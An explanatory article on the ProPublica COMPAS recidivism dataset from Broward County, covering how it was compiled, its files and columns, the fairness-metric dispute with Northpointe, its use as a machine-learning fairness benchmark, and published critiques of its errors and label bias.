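# The ProPublica COMPAS dataset as a benchmark in machine-learning fairness research, and its critics

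## How ProPublica built the dataset and what it contains

The ProPublica COMPAS dataset contains records on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The American news organisation ProPublica compiled it to check a commercial risk score for racial bias, and published it in May 2016 with the article reporting the results. For each person, it links the score to the person's criminal record before and after the day of scoring. Although ProPublica did not build it for this purpose, the dataset later became a standard test set for researchers in machine-learning fairness, who study how a predictive model's errors differ between groups and how to reduce those differences.

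### The tool and the reasons for an audit

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment instrument, a structured tool that uses facts about a person to estimate risks such as re-arrest or missing a court date. Northpointe, now called equivant, makes it. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article behind the dataset, describes scores that Northpointe derives from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of these, and criminal records supply the rest. The questions cover, for instance, whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the defendant got into fights at school, but not race. Northpointe keeps the calculation secret, so an outsider who suspects bias has little choice but to compare the scores with what people went on to do.

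By 2016 there had been few independent attempts at this. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, had asked the federal sentencing commission in 2014 to study bias in risk scores, and the commission had not done so. The researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh had reviewed 19 instruments and found that most had only one or two validation studies behind them, frequently by the instrument's own developers. On racial bias, Desmarais told ProPublica, "The data do not exist." (Five years later she was a co-author of the best-known critique of what researchers did with the data once they existed, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*.)

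Broward County suited the purpose because its sheriff's office scored nearly everyone with COMPAS soon after booking, and Florida has strong open-records laws. The office had adopted COMPAS in 2008 to help decide whom to release before trial, hoping to relieve crowded jails. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than two hundred datasets, calls ProPublica's dataset a convenience sample, consisting of two years of scores from a single county where the records were comparatively easy to get and link.

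### From scores to outcomes

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methodology that accompanied the article, describes how ProPublica built the dataset. Through a public records request to the sheriff's office, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. Because Broward mainly used COMPAS for decisions about release before trial, ProPublica discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages and kept the 11,757 people scored at the pretrial stage. Each person had at least three scores from 1 to 10, for recidivism, for violence and for failure to appear in court. COMPAS labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica analysed only the recidivism and violence scores.

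The reporters then looked up these people's criminal histories before and after they were scored. They downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, dated through April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website. They got jail records from January 2013 to April 2016 from the sheriff's office, and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections website. They matched the criminal records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth, as researchers at Florida State University had done in a 2010 validation study of COMPAS in the same county.

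Matching records by name and date of birth can fail when a clerk mistypes either one. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15 (3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points). If that rate holds for all 11,757 people, about 440 of them have the wrong criminal record attached to their score.

It was also not always clear which arrest had led to which score. ProPublica matched a case to a score if the arrest or charge date fell within 30 days of the COMPAS assessment. If the reporters could find no such case for a person, they removed that person from the analyses that depended on it.

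Finally, ProPublica defined the outcome, recidivism. Northpointe's 2009 validation study had defined it as an arrest with fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. ProPublica interpreted this as a new criminal offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime for which the person was scored. It excluded traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges filed after the screening for crimes committed before it. For most of the analysis, it counted only new arrests within two years because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score predicts a new offence within two years of the assessment.

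Those two years start at the COMPAS screening. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey of the field, instead describes the outcome as a new arrest within two years of release from prison. But these are pretrial defendants, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that 69 percent of them seem to have taken the COMPAS survey on the day they entered jail or the day after. For people with no new arrest, ProPublica subtracted later time behind bars and kept only those who had spent two full years outside jail or prison. Arrests outside Broward County do not count, according to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, because the charges come from the county's database.

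### The files, and why papers disagree about their size

ProPublica put the data and its code on GitHub, in a repository titled *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. The main item there is `compas.db`, a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and scores. Most researchers work instead from the spreadsheet files (CSV files) that ProPublica exported from it, and above all from `compas-scores-two-years.csv`, the two-year file. The number of people shrinks at each stage:

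| People | Who remains | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|
| 18,610 | Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | The records request |
| 11,757 | Those scored before trial | `compas-scores.csv` |
| 10,331 | Those left after two early removals | `cox-parsed.csv` |
| 7,214 | Those with a new arrest within two years, or two years at liberty | `compas-scores-two-years.csv` |
| 6,172 | Those in the two-year file who also have usable case information | ProPublica's regressions, many fairness papers |

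Barenstein, an economist who examined the files in detail, could only partly explain the drop from 11,757 people to 10,331. ProPublica left out 719 people because it could not find case or arrest information for them. It also dropped the last 756 identification numbers, and nobody seems to know why. The numbers do not run in order of date, so many of these people had a full two years of follow-up. The two groups overlap, so the total loss is 1,426. ProPublica then applied its two-year window, which reduced the total to 7,214, but it made an error that inflates the share of people re-arrested.

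ProPublica used all 7,214 people in the two-year file to count how often the score was right, because this required only a score and an outcome for each person. Its regression models also took account of the charge, so each person had to be matched to the right case, and filtering for this reduced the sample to 6,172. Responsibly's *Demo*, a re-run of ProPublica's notebook in a software package for fairness analysis, lists the filters. They remove people whose charge date lies more than 30 days from the arrest, people with no COMPAS case, and ordinary traffic offences, of which there were two. The 30-day rule therefore applies mainly to the smaller sample, and a researcher who trains a model directly on the two-year file has not applied it.

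ProPublica also ran a Cox regression, which estimates how the rate of new arrests over time depends on the score, on 10,314 people. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends this larger sample by arguing that the technique takes time into account and can therefore use people with less than two years of follow-up. *Algorithmic Fairness* gives yet another size for the dataset, 6,167. In a paper's experiments section, "the COMPAS dataset" can mean any of several sets of people.

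### The columns

The two-year file has more than fifty columns. These are the main ones, going by the documentation that Fabris and colleagues wrote for it:

| Kind | Columns |
|---|---|
| Identity | `name`, `first`, `last`, `dob` (date of birth) |
| Demographics | `sex`, `race`, `age`, `age_cat` (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45) |
| Criminal history | `priors_count`, `juv_fel_count`, `juv_misd_count`, `juv_other_count` |
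| Current case | `c_charge_degree` (felony or misdemeanour), `c_charge_desc`, `c_offense_date`, `c_jail_in`, `c_jail_out` |
| COMPAS | `compas_screening_date`, `decile_score`, `score_text`, `v_decile_score`, `v_score_text` |
| Outcome | `two_year_recid`, `is_recid`, `is_violent_recid`, and the date and charge of the new offence |

Fairness researchers use race or sex as the protected attribute (A), the characteristic across which they compare a model's results. The model uses age, charge and criminal history as features (X) to predict the outcome label (Y), which is re-arrest within two years. The dataset does not include the answers to the 137 COMPAS questions, so anyone who trains a model on it is building a new predictor that is much simpler than COMPAS. The dataset also includes the original COMPAS scores for comparison.

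The column `two_year_recid` marks a new arrest within two years, while `is_recid` marks one at any time before the records end. Barenstein counts 220 people for whom only `is_recid` is true. ProPublica calculated `age` as of April 2016, so everyone is one to three years older in the file than when they were scored. Several columns are exact duplicates of others, one is empty, and Fabris and colleagues could not establish what a few others mean.

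The race column follows the sheriff's office's classification. The Criminal Justice Datasheets entry could not determine whether defendants reported their own race or an officer recorded it for them, and Bao and colleagues point out that the categories treat Hispanic as a race, not an ethnicity. The sample of 6,172 includes 3,175 Black defendants, 2,103 white, 509 Hispanic, 343 under "other", 31 Asian and 11 Native American. Because some of these groups are so small, comparisons by race on this dataset are nearly always between Black and white defendants. Women make up 19 percent of the sample.

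### People under their own names

ProPublica left each person's first name, last name and date of birth in the same row as the charges, and Fabris and colleagues call re-identification trivial. Nobody asked these people for consent, and probably nobody told them about the dataset.

ProPublica could get the underlying records because most were already public. Still, downloading thousands of records is different from looking up one defendant on a clerk's website, and public arrest records do harm. One of the teenagers in *Machine Bias*, whose felony burglary charge ended as misdemeanour trespassing, said that McDonald's and a dollar store had both turned her down because of her background. The matching errors add to the harm, since some people presumably appear under their own names with somebody else's offences. Fairness methods don't need defendants' names, but the standard download includes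 them, and ProPublica has not updated the files since 2017.

### Four measures from two tables

To see how COMPAS performed, ProPublica grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk" and counted the people in the two-year file by score and outcome:

| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
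| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Nearly all the measures in the fairness literature come out of tables like this one.

- The **base rate** is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome. For Black defendants it is 1,901 out of 3,696, or 51.4 percent. For white defendants it is 966 out of 2,454, or 39.4 percent.
- The **false positive rate** looks only at people with no new arrest and gives the share whom COMPAS had rated higher risk: 805 out of 1,795 (44.8 percent) for Black defendants, 349 out of 1,488 (23.5 percent) for white defendants.
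- The **false negative rate** looks only at people with a new arrest and gives the share whom COMPAS had rated low risk: 532 out of 1,901 (28.0 percent) against 461 out of 966 (47.7 percent).
- The **positive predictive value** starts from the score instead. Among people rated higher risk, it is the share with a new arrest: 1,369 out of 2,174 (63.0 percent) against 505 out of 854 (59.1 percent).

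For the sample of 6,172, Responsibly computed the same measures. The false positive rates are 42.3 percent for Black defendants and 22.0 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rates are 28.5 and 49.6 percent. The pattern is the same, but individual figures shift by up to two and a half points, which can explain why two papers report slightly different disparities "on COMPAS".

The four measures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *b*. The number rightly rated higher risk is *n* × *b* × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate, and the number wrongly rated higher risk is *n* × (1 − *b*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes the ratio of wrong to right at (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together gives

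FPR = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion "unequivocally" and defended the score on the grounds of predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating corresponded to about the same chance of re-arrest for either group. The table includes both sets of figures, and the formula explains how both can be correct. The first factor, *b* / (1 − *b*), is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if the positive predictive value and the false negative rate were identical for the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. As long as the base rates differ and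 prediction is imperfect, no score can equalise all three measures.

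## How the dataset became a standard test for fairness methods

The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe left machine-learning researchers with a well-defined problem. A model can usually equalise one or two of the error measures between groups, but it loses some accuracy in doing so. Researchers wanted to know how much accuracy is lost and which method loses the least. They needed data with an outcome and a group label for each person, and ProPublica's two-year file had both.

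### A typical experiment

A fairness benchmark is a shared dataset on which researchers compare methods by their accuracy and by the disparities they leave between groups. On the COMPAS data, the experiment usually goes like this:

1. Choose the features X, the protected attribute A (usually race) and the label Y.
2. Split the people at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train an ordinary classifier as a baseline, ignoring fairness.
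4. Apply a fairness intervention, meaning a change to the data, the training or the decision rule that should reduce a disparity.
5. Compare accuracy and the gap between groups on the test set, with and without the intervention.

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) was an early and influential test of a fairness method on the dataset, and appeared five months after ProPublica released it. Zafar and colleagues wanted to train classifiers whose error rates do not differ between groups. They kept only Black and white defendants "for simplicity", which left 5,278 people from ProPublica's filtered sample. Of these, 52 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again within two years. The features, taken from ProPublica's analysis, were age category, sex, race, number of prior offences and whether the charge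 was a felony. Zafar and colleagues noted that they were not looking for the best predictors of re-arrest. They randomly split the people in half five times and averaged the results.

Their baseline, an ordinary logistic regression, was right for 66.8 percent of people. A model that always predicts "no new arrest" would be right for 53 percent. The baseline's false positive rate was 35 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 31 and 61 percent, respectively.

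The intervention adds a constraint to the training. The model still minimises its usual loss, but only among solutions that satisfy

−*c* ≤ (1/*N*) Σ (*z* − *z̄*) × *g*(*y*, *x*) ≤ *c*

Here the sum runs over the *N* people in the training set, *z* is 0 or 1 depending on a person's group, *z̄* is its average, and *g* measures the model's mistakes. To target false positives, Zafar and colleagues set

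*g*(*y*, *x*) = min(0, ((1 − *y*)/2) × *y* × *d*(*x*))

The label *y* is 1 for a new arrest and −1 for none, and *d*(*x*) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the side where the model predicts re-arrest. For someone with a new arrest, (1 − *y*)/2 is zero, so *g* is zero. For someone without one, *g* is zero if the model gets them right and minus their distance from the boundary if it doesn't. The sum therefore estimates the covariance between group membership and false positives. A small *c* keeps these mistakes from being concentrated in one group. The covariance stands in for the false positive rate, which is much harder to constrain directly.

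Zafar and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One retrains the classifier with ever higher penalties for mistakes about people in the group with the higher error rate. The other, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published in 2016, leaves the classifier alone and gives each group its own decision threshold. These are the results when each method tries to equalise both error rates, with gaps given as the Black rate minus the white rate:

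| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 66.8% | 18 points | −30 points |
| Covariance constraint | 66.1% | 3 points | −11 points |
| Higher penalties | 66.0% | 1 point | −9 points |
| Separate thresholds | 64.5% | −1 point | −1 point |

The new method removed most of the false positive gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the cruder penalty method did about as well, and only separate thresholds nearly closed both gaps. Zafar and colleagues suspected that their method fell short because 2,639 training examples were too few to estimate the covariance well. The test sets were the same size, so the standard error of an accuracy of 66 percent is about 0.9 points on a single split, and a difference of 0.1 points is too small to show which method is better.

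Each of these four models is a new predictor of re-arrest that uses five facts about a person and not the COMPAS score. Each performs about as well as COMPAS, which was right for about 65 percent of the Black and white defendants in the two-year file when medium and high ratings are counted as predictions of re-arrest. The baseline's errors are also lopsided in the same direction as those of COMPAS, as expected, since both predict the same outcome with the same unequal base rates. But narrowing the gap in the new model neither changes nor tests the COMPAS score. When researchers report that they reduced bias "on COMPAS", they have usually reduced it in a model they trained themselves.

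Later researchers kept this basic design and varied the steps. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers for tabular data. Researchers changed the training data in 123 of them, for instance by relabelling some people, changed the training process in 212, as Zafar and colleagues did, and adjusted a trained model or its output in 56. Some publications combine these approaches. Logistic regression is the most common classifier, and 70 percent of the publications test a method on only one kind of classifier. Researchers most often put 80 or 70 percent of the data into the training set, but 92 of the 324 publications with experiments do not report the split.

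### Why researchers chose this dataset

Anyone could download the data for free, without an application or an agreement. That is unusual for criminal justice records, which often take months to obtain. The dataset was also small and tabular, so an experiment like the one above needs little computing power.

The alternatives were less appealing. Adult, the most popular fairness dataset, comes from a 1994 US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a task Fabris and colleagues call contrived. German Credit covers 1,000 people who borrowed from a German bank in the 1970s, and because of a coding problem, researchers can't reliably tell their sex. ProPublica's data was more recent and concerned a prediction that courts and jails use.

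The COMPAS dataset also had the right statistical properties. Fabris and colleagues argue that the fundamental merit of all three datasets is that they come from human processes, record protected attributes and have different base rates across groups. The different base rates matter because researchers need a gap between groups to test whether an intervention narrows it, and an ordinary classifier produces a large gap on the COMPAS data. Using a well-known dataset also reassures readers that the researcher did not invent data to suit the algorithm.

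Finally, the dataset was famous because *Machine Bias* had made the COMPAS score the standard example of an unfair algorithm, and the argument that followed was about the same fairness measures that researchers were studying. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) cites the dispute on its first page to illustrate how different definitions of fairness lead to different verdicts.

AIF360, IBM's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, made the data easier to use. The first version included more than 71 bias metrics, nine mitigation algorithms and ready-made interfaces to seven datasets: Adult, German Credit, COMPAS, Bank Marketing and three versions of a medical expenditure survey. One of its stated aims was to let researchers share and benchmark their algorithms. A single function call returns the COMPAS data as features and labels. The default features are sex,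 age, race, juvenile and adult criminal history, and the current charge. They do not include the COMPAS score, so this toolkit too encourages users to train a new model.

mlr3fairness, a toolkit for the R programming language, also includes a version of the data with 6,172 people. Its developers warn that nobody should use the dataset to benchmark new fairness methods, and say they include it to "raise awareness for this issue".

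### How widely researchers use it

Three surveys counted how often researchers use the dataset. Fabris and colleagues reviewed fairness articles from seven major conferences and several workshops. Hort and colleagues looked only at bias mitigation for tabular classifiers. The most recent survey, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), searched for studies that mention both software and fairness.

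| Survey | Period | Publications | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabris and colleagues | 2014 to June 2021 | 558 | 118 | 81 (15%) | 35 |
| Hort and colleagues | To July 2022 | 324 | 249 | 166 (51%) | 97 |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | To September 2025 | 95 | 48 | 30 (32%) | 37 |

The surveys cover different kinds of work, so their percentages don't show a rise and then a fall. Many of the 558 articles cover images, text and other material for which a table of defendants is no use. About half of the publications that test classifiers on tabular data use COMPAS. The software studies are a much smaller group, and they use German Credit more often than COMPAS.

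The publications surveyed by Hort and colleagues most often use two datasets, and 90 percent use four or fewer. Of the 81 datasets in the survey, 48 appear in only one publication. Given the counts for Adult and COMPAS, at least 28 percent of the publications must use both. If a paper uses only COMPAS and one other dataset, a quirk of the COMPAS data could affect half of its evidence.

### The feedback loop

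Bao and colleagues argue that the popularity of the dataset sustains itself. Once an influential paper tests a method on the data, researchers who propose a rival method have to use the same data to compare the two. After a few rounds, reviewers expect to see the dataset, and leaving it out becomes "a dangerous gamble" for authors who want their paper accepted. Reviewers may also ask for another experiment after submission, and machine-learning conferences sometimes give authors less than a week to respond. That is enough time to download a familiar dataset like COMPAS, but not to obtain and understand new criminal justice data.

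Counts of dataset use show that fairness research is concentrated on a few datasets, and researchers openly appeal to precedent. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020), for example, keeps only Black and white defendants "in line with other research", adding that the other groups are small enough to cause problems in training and evaluation. In the same passage where they report the objections of Bao and colleagues, Hort and colleagues recommend that researchers use at least Adult and COMPAS so that others can easily compare results.

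The role of reviewers is less certain. Bao and colleagues give no counts of reviews that ask for COMPAS, papers that reviewers rejected for leaving it out, or experiments that authors added during a rebuttal. Their account of reviewing and rebuttals seems to rest mostly on their own experience, and they present as opinion their judgement that researchers overuse the dataset. Several of them work in the field, so they are well placed to know, but a free, famous and convenient dataset could have become this popular without pressure from reviewers. Fabris and colleagues describe similar incentives, but they qualify their account with "probably" and cite Bao and colleagues for part of it, so it is not independent evidence.

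### One name, many datasets

The main argument for a shared benchmark is that readers can compare the results of different methods when they are tested on the same data. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) checked whether this holds for COMPAS. They tried to reconstruct what 69 publications that use the dataset, all from 2021 or earlier, had done with the race column.

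In ten of the 69 studies, it was unclear how the researchers handled the racial categories. The other 59 used eight strategies. In 38, the researchers removed some racial groups, most commonly keeping only Black and white defendants. In 20, they kept everyone but merged groups. Only one study kept all six racial categories, and 53 ended up with two groups. The researchers also started from different versions of the file.

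These choices change who is in the sample and which groups the researcher compares. Here is what four of them do to the 7,214 people in the two-year file:

| Treatment of race | People left | Resulting groups |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only Black and white defendants | 6,150 | 60% Black, 40% white |
| Merge everyone who is not Black | 7,214 | 51% Black, 49% other |
| Merge everyone who is not white | 7,214 | 34% white, 66% not white |
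| Merge only Asian and Native American defendants into "other" | 7,214 | 51% Black, 34% white, 15% Hispanic or other |

A "racial gap in false positive rates" is a different quantity in each row. The fourth treatment comes from *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022). Treatments differ even within a single toolkit, AIF360, where one loader applies ProPublica's filters and then codes race as "Caucasian" or "Not Caucasian", while another has an option to keep only Black and white defendants. Researchers who agree on which defendants to include may still choose different features. *Ethical Adversaries* and the experiment by Zafar and colleagues both use 5,278 defendants, but the first uses 12 features and the second uses five.

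Researchers have a practical reason to drop or merge small groups. Splitting the filtered sample in half, for example, would leave only about five Native American defendants in the test set, far too few to estimate an error rate. Simson and colleagues accept that this problem has no easy solution, but they would prefer researchers to report the uncertainty rather than remove the people, because research on the unfair treatment of minorities should not routinely exclude them. They also suspect that many researchers choose two groups simply because it makes the methods and comparisons easier.

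Papers often give too little detail for anyone to repeat their experiments exactly. Simson and colleagues looked at 262 prediction experiments on a range of datasets, including COMPAS. In 132 of them, a reader would have to guess which features were used or could not work them out at all. The predicted outcome was unclear in 41 and the protected attribute in 23. Source code was available for 108 of the 280 experiments in the full collection.

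It is not yet clear whether the inconsistencies change which method performs best on COMPAS. Simson and colleagues tested this on a different dataset, Bank Marketing, which records a Portuguese bank's sales calls. Nine publications had prepared it in seven different ways. The researchers trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. The accuracy rankings (by F1 score, which combines precision and recall) were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, so a model's fairness rank on one version barely predicted its rank on another. The result may not fully carry over to COMPAS, because some of the Bank Marketing versions use different protected attributes (age in one, marital status or job in another), whereas most COMPAS papers use race. Even so, a fairness ranking from one version of COMPAS may not hold for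 another.

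## Errors in the files and in what they measure

Most of these experiments start from the two-year file, which contains a mistake ProPublica made in 2016. Barenstein appears to have been the first to report it, three years later. Northpointe had used the same data in its rebuttal of ProPublica and did not notice the mistake.

### The 998 extra people

ProPublica's arrest records end on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica should have left all of these people out, but its rule kept anyone with either two years at liberty or a new arrest within two years. As a result, the file includes 998 people scored after 1 April 2014 who had a new arrest, and omits everyone scored in the same months who did not.

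Barenstein's correction is to drop everyone scored after 1 April 2014:

| | Two-year file | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% (2,035 of 3,317) | 52% (1,412 of 2,694) |
| False positive rate | 32.3% (1,282 of 3,963) | 32.3% (1,282 of 3,963) |
| False negative rate | 37.4% (1,216 of 3,251) | 37.3% (841 of 2,253) |

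He checked the lower base rate with a survival curve, which follows each person for as long as the records allow and so doesn't need the two-year rule. The curve's estimate is that 34 percent of the 10,331 people in the larger file had a new arrest within two years.

The correction leaves ProPublica's central finding intact. It removes only people with a new arrest, so the false positive rates stay the same for both groups. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 people removed had similar scores to the others with a new arrest. COMPAS rated 62 percent of those removed higher risk, against 63 percent of the others. In the corrected data, the false negative rates are 27.9 percent for Black defendants and 48.8 percent for white defendants. The correction weakens Northpointe's defence a little more, because the positive predictive values fall to 54.6 percent for Black defendants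 and 48.6 percent for white defendants, and the gap between them grows from 4 points to 6.

The mistake matters more for a benchmark than it did for ProPublica. In the two-year file, COMPAS is right for 65.4 percent of people, about 10 points better than a model that always predicts "no new arrest". In the corrected data, COMPAS's accuracy hardly changes, but the model that always predicts "no new arrest" is right for 63.8 percent, so the lead shrinks to 2 points.

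The error rates of COMPAS hold steady only because Northpointe had set the score beforehand. A model trained on the file learns from the inflated base rate. If the 998 resemble the other people with a new arrest, their presence multiplies the odds of re-arrest by 3,251/2,253, or about 1.44. Someone with a 41 percent chance of re-arrest then looks like a 50 percent case, and a model with the usual 50 percent cut-off flags too many people, which raises its false positive rate and lowers its false negative rate. Fabris and colleagues also warn of data leakage. Everyone in the file with a screening date after 1 April 2014 has a new arrest, so a model that uses the date predicts those 998 outcomes correctly from the date alone.

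ProPublica calculated defendants' ages as of April 2016 rather than at screening, so someone scored at 24 can appear as 26 and be wrongly placed in the 25-to-45 group. Age is one of the best predictors in the file, so the error is worth fixing, and anyone can do so using the dates of birth and screening.

### Arrests and offences

A few lines of code can fix both mistakes. Bao and colleagues are more concerned with what the columns mean, and they find problems with the label, the protected attribute, the features and the sample.

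The label is a new arrest, but a court wants to predict a new offence. Some people offend without being caught, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. Such errors cause label bias when they are more common in one group than another, for instance because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily.

The label also covers the wrong period for a decision about release before trial. That decision concerns what a defendant might do while the case is open, and Bao and colleagues note that US courts accept few grounds for detention beyond preventing flight and violent crime. ProPublica's two-year window continues even if the case closes sooner. Bao and colleagues argue that an arrest after the case closes belongs to a new prediction period, with a new assessment. The window does match Northpointe's guide, so the label fits the score's stated purpose better than the decision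 for which Broward County used it.

Some researchers hope to avoid label bias by counting only arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined that idea using an FBI database of incidents known to the police. They took about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim, and both recorded as Black or white. They then calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

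| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, contrary to the usual assumption. Much of this gap comes from where the offenses took place. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each area, but Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5 percent of those with a white offender.

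Fogliato and colleagues also ran regressions that adjust for the circumstances of each incident. The estimated association between race and arrest changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents were included, so they caution against relying on any single estimate. They suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes with Black victims, or that communities with little trust in the police may cooperate less, but these explanations can't be distinguished using the database.

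These figures also can't be applied to the COMPAS data, because Florida is not among the 16 states and the database leaves out crimes that nobody reported, which in 2019 included about three in five violent victimisations. The label in the two-year file also mixes violent offences with many others. For drug offences, the evidence points the other way. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The overall direction of the label's bias is therefore unclear.

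An invented example shows how label bias can affect a fairness experiment. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 400 in each group reoffend. Police catch 300 of the reoffenders in Group 1 and 200 in Group 2, and arrest nobody who is innocent. A perfect predictor flags exactly the 400 people in each group who will reoffend.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend, all flagged | 400 | 400 |
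| People with a new arrest | 300 | 200 |
| People with no new arrest | 700 | 800 |
| Flagged people with no new arrest | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 14.3% | 25.0% |

On the recorded labels, this predictor looks unfair to Group 2, even though it makes no mistakes. Suppose a researcher applies a fairness intervention to lower Group 2's recorded false positive rate to 14.3 percent. The model can then flag only 114 of the 200 people in Group 2 who reoffend without an arrest. It can't tell them apart from the 200 who reoffend and are arrested, so it has to stop flagging about 43 percent of both, or 171 people, all of whom reoffend. The true false negative rate rises from zero to 43 percent in Group 2 and stays at zero in Group 1.

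The researcher could instead raise Group 1 to 25 percent, but only by flagging 75 people who never reoffend. Either way, the intervention creates a real disparity that appears as progress in the experiment's results. Testing on held-out people doesn't help because, as Fabris and colleagues point out, the training and test labels contain the same bias.

### Race and criminal history

Race, the protected attribute, is also recorded with errors. In slides for their paper, Bao and colleagues describe race in pretrial data as observed by others instead of self-reported, though the available documentation doesn't show how Broward County recorded it. They also cite a study of criminal justice records that found officers described race inconsistently for everyone except people designated as Black. If Broward's records are similar, the errors mostly affect who is recorded as white.

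The files also list Hispanic as a race, so a defendant who is both white and Hispanic is recorded as only one of the two. Whoever filled in the form chose which, and that choice determines whether a comparison of Black and white defendants includes that person.

The criminal-history features come from arrests and charges, so they have the same problem as the label. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, as saying that police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, so three past arrests revealed little about a Black man but were a bad sign in a white man. A model that treats three prior arrests the same for everyone would then overestimate how likely the Black man is to offend. Checking its predictions against the label may not reveal the mistake, because the policing that led to his earlier arrests can also lead to the next one.

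ProPublica's data lacks much of the information COMPAS uses. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the score from this data, supplemented with probation records from the county clerk. The recidivism and violence scores use 40 questionnaire items in five groups, and they could compute only 15 of them. They had all four items on criminal involvement, eight of nine on past violence and three of five on noncompliance, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Anyone who tries to explain COMPAS scores from the file therefore risks attributing the influence of missing items to the columns it contains. A new model trained on the file doesn't have this problem, but it has to rely even more heavily on age and arrest history.

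Rudin and colleagues also found people with long or serious criminal records who had the lowest possible risk score. One man with a score of 1 had a history that included cocaine trafficking and domestic battery by strangulation. They suspect that someone entered the wrong information when calculating the scores. That is plausible because the questionnaire has 137 items, and if 1 percent of entries were wrong, about three in four questionnaires would contain at least one error. But ProPublica's matching errors could produce the same pattern by attaching one person's long record to another person's low score. Because the COMPAS calculation is secret, Rudin and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right in a given case.

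### Who is in the sample, and who counts as higher risk

When a judge detains a defendant, researchers cannot observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. This is known as the selective labels problem.

ProPublica tried to allow for detention by subtracting time behind bars, but only for people with no new arrest. If two people were scored in December 2013 and each spent the next six months in jail, one who was then arrested again would stay in the file, while one who was not would drop out for having less than two years at liberty by April 2016. Barenstein estimates that about nine in ten people with no new arrest meet the two-year requirement if screened before mid-January 2014, but only 71 percent do if screened around 1 April. The effect on the base rate seems small, since moving his cut-off back to 15 January leaves it almost unchanged at 36.3 percent.

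The effect on the range of scores is harder to judge. If people with high scores were more likely to stay in custody, the file contains too few of them, and Bao and colleagues warn that this can distort estimates of how well a score predicts. Fabris and colleagues add that the dataset doesn't clearly show who was detained and who was released before trial, so researchers have to guess from other columns. Everyone in the dataset also comes from one county, and arrest rates can differ widely from place to place, as they do between Memphis and Nashville.

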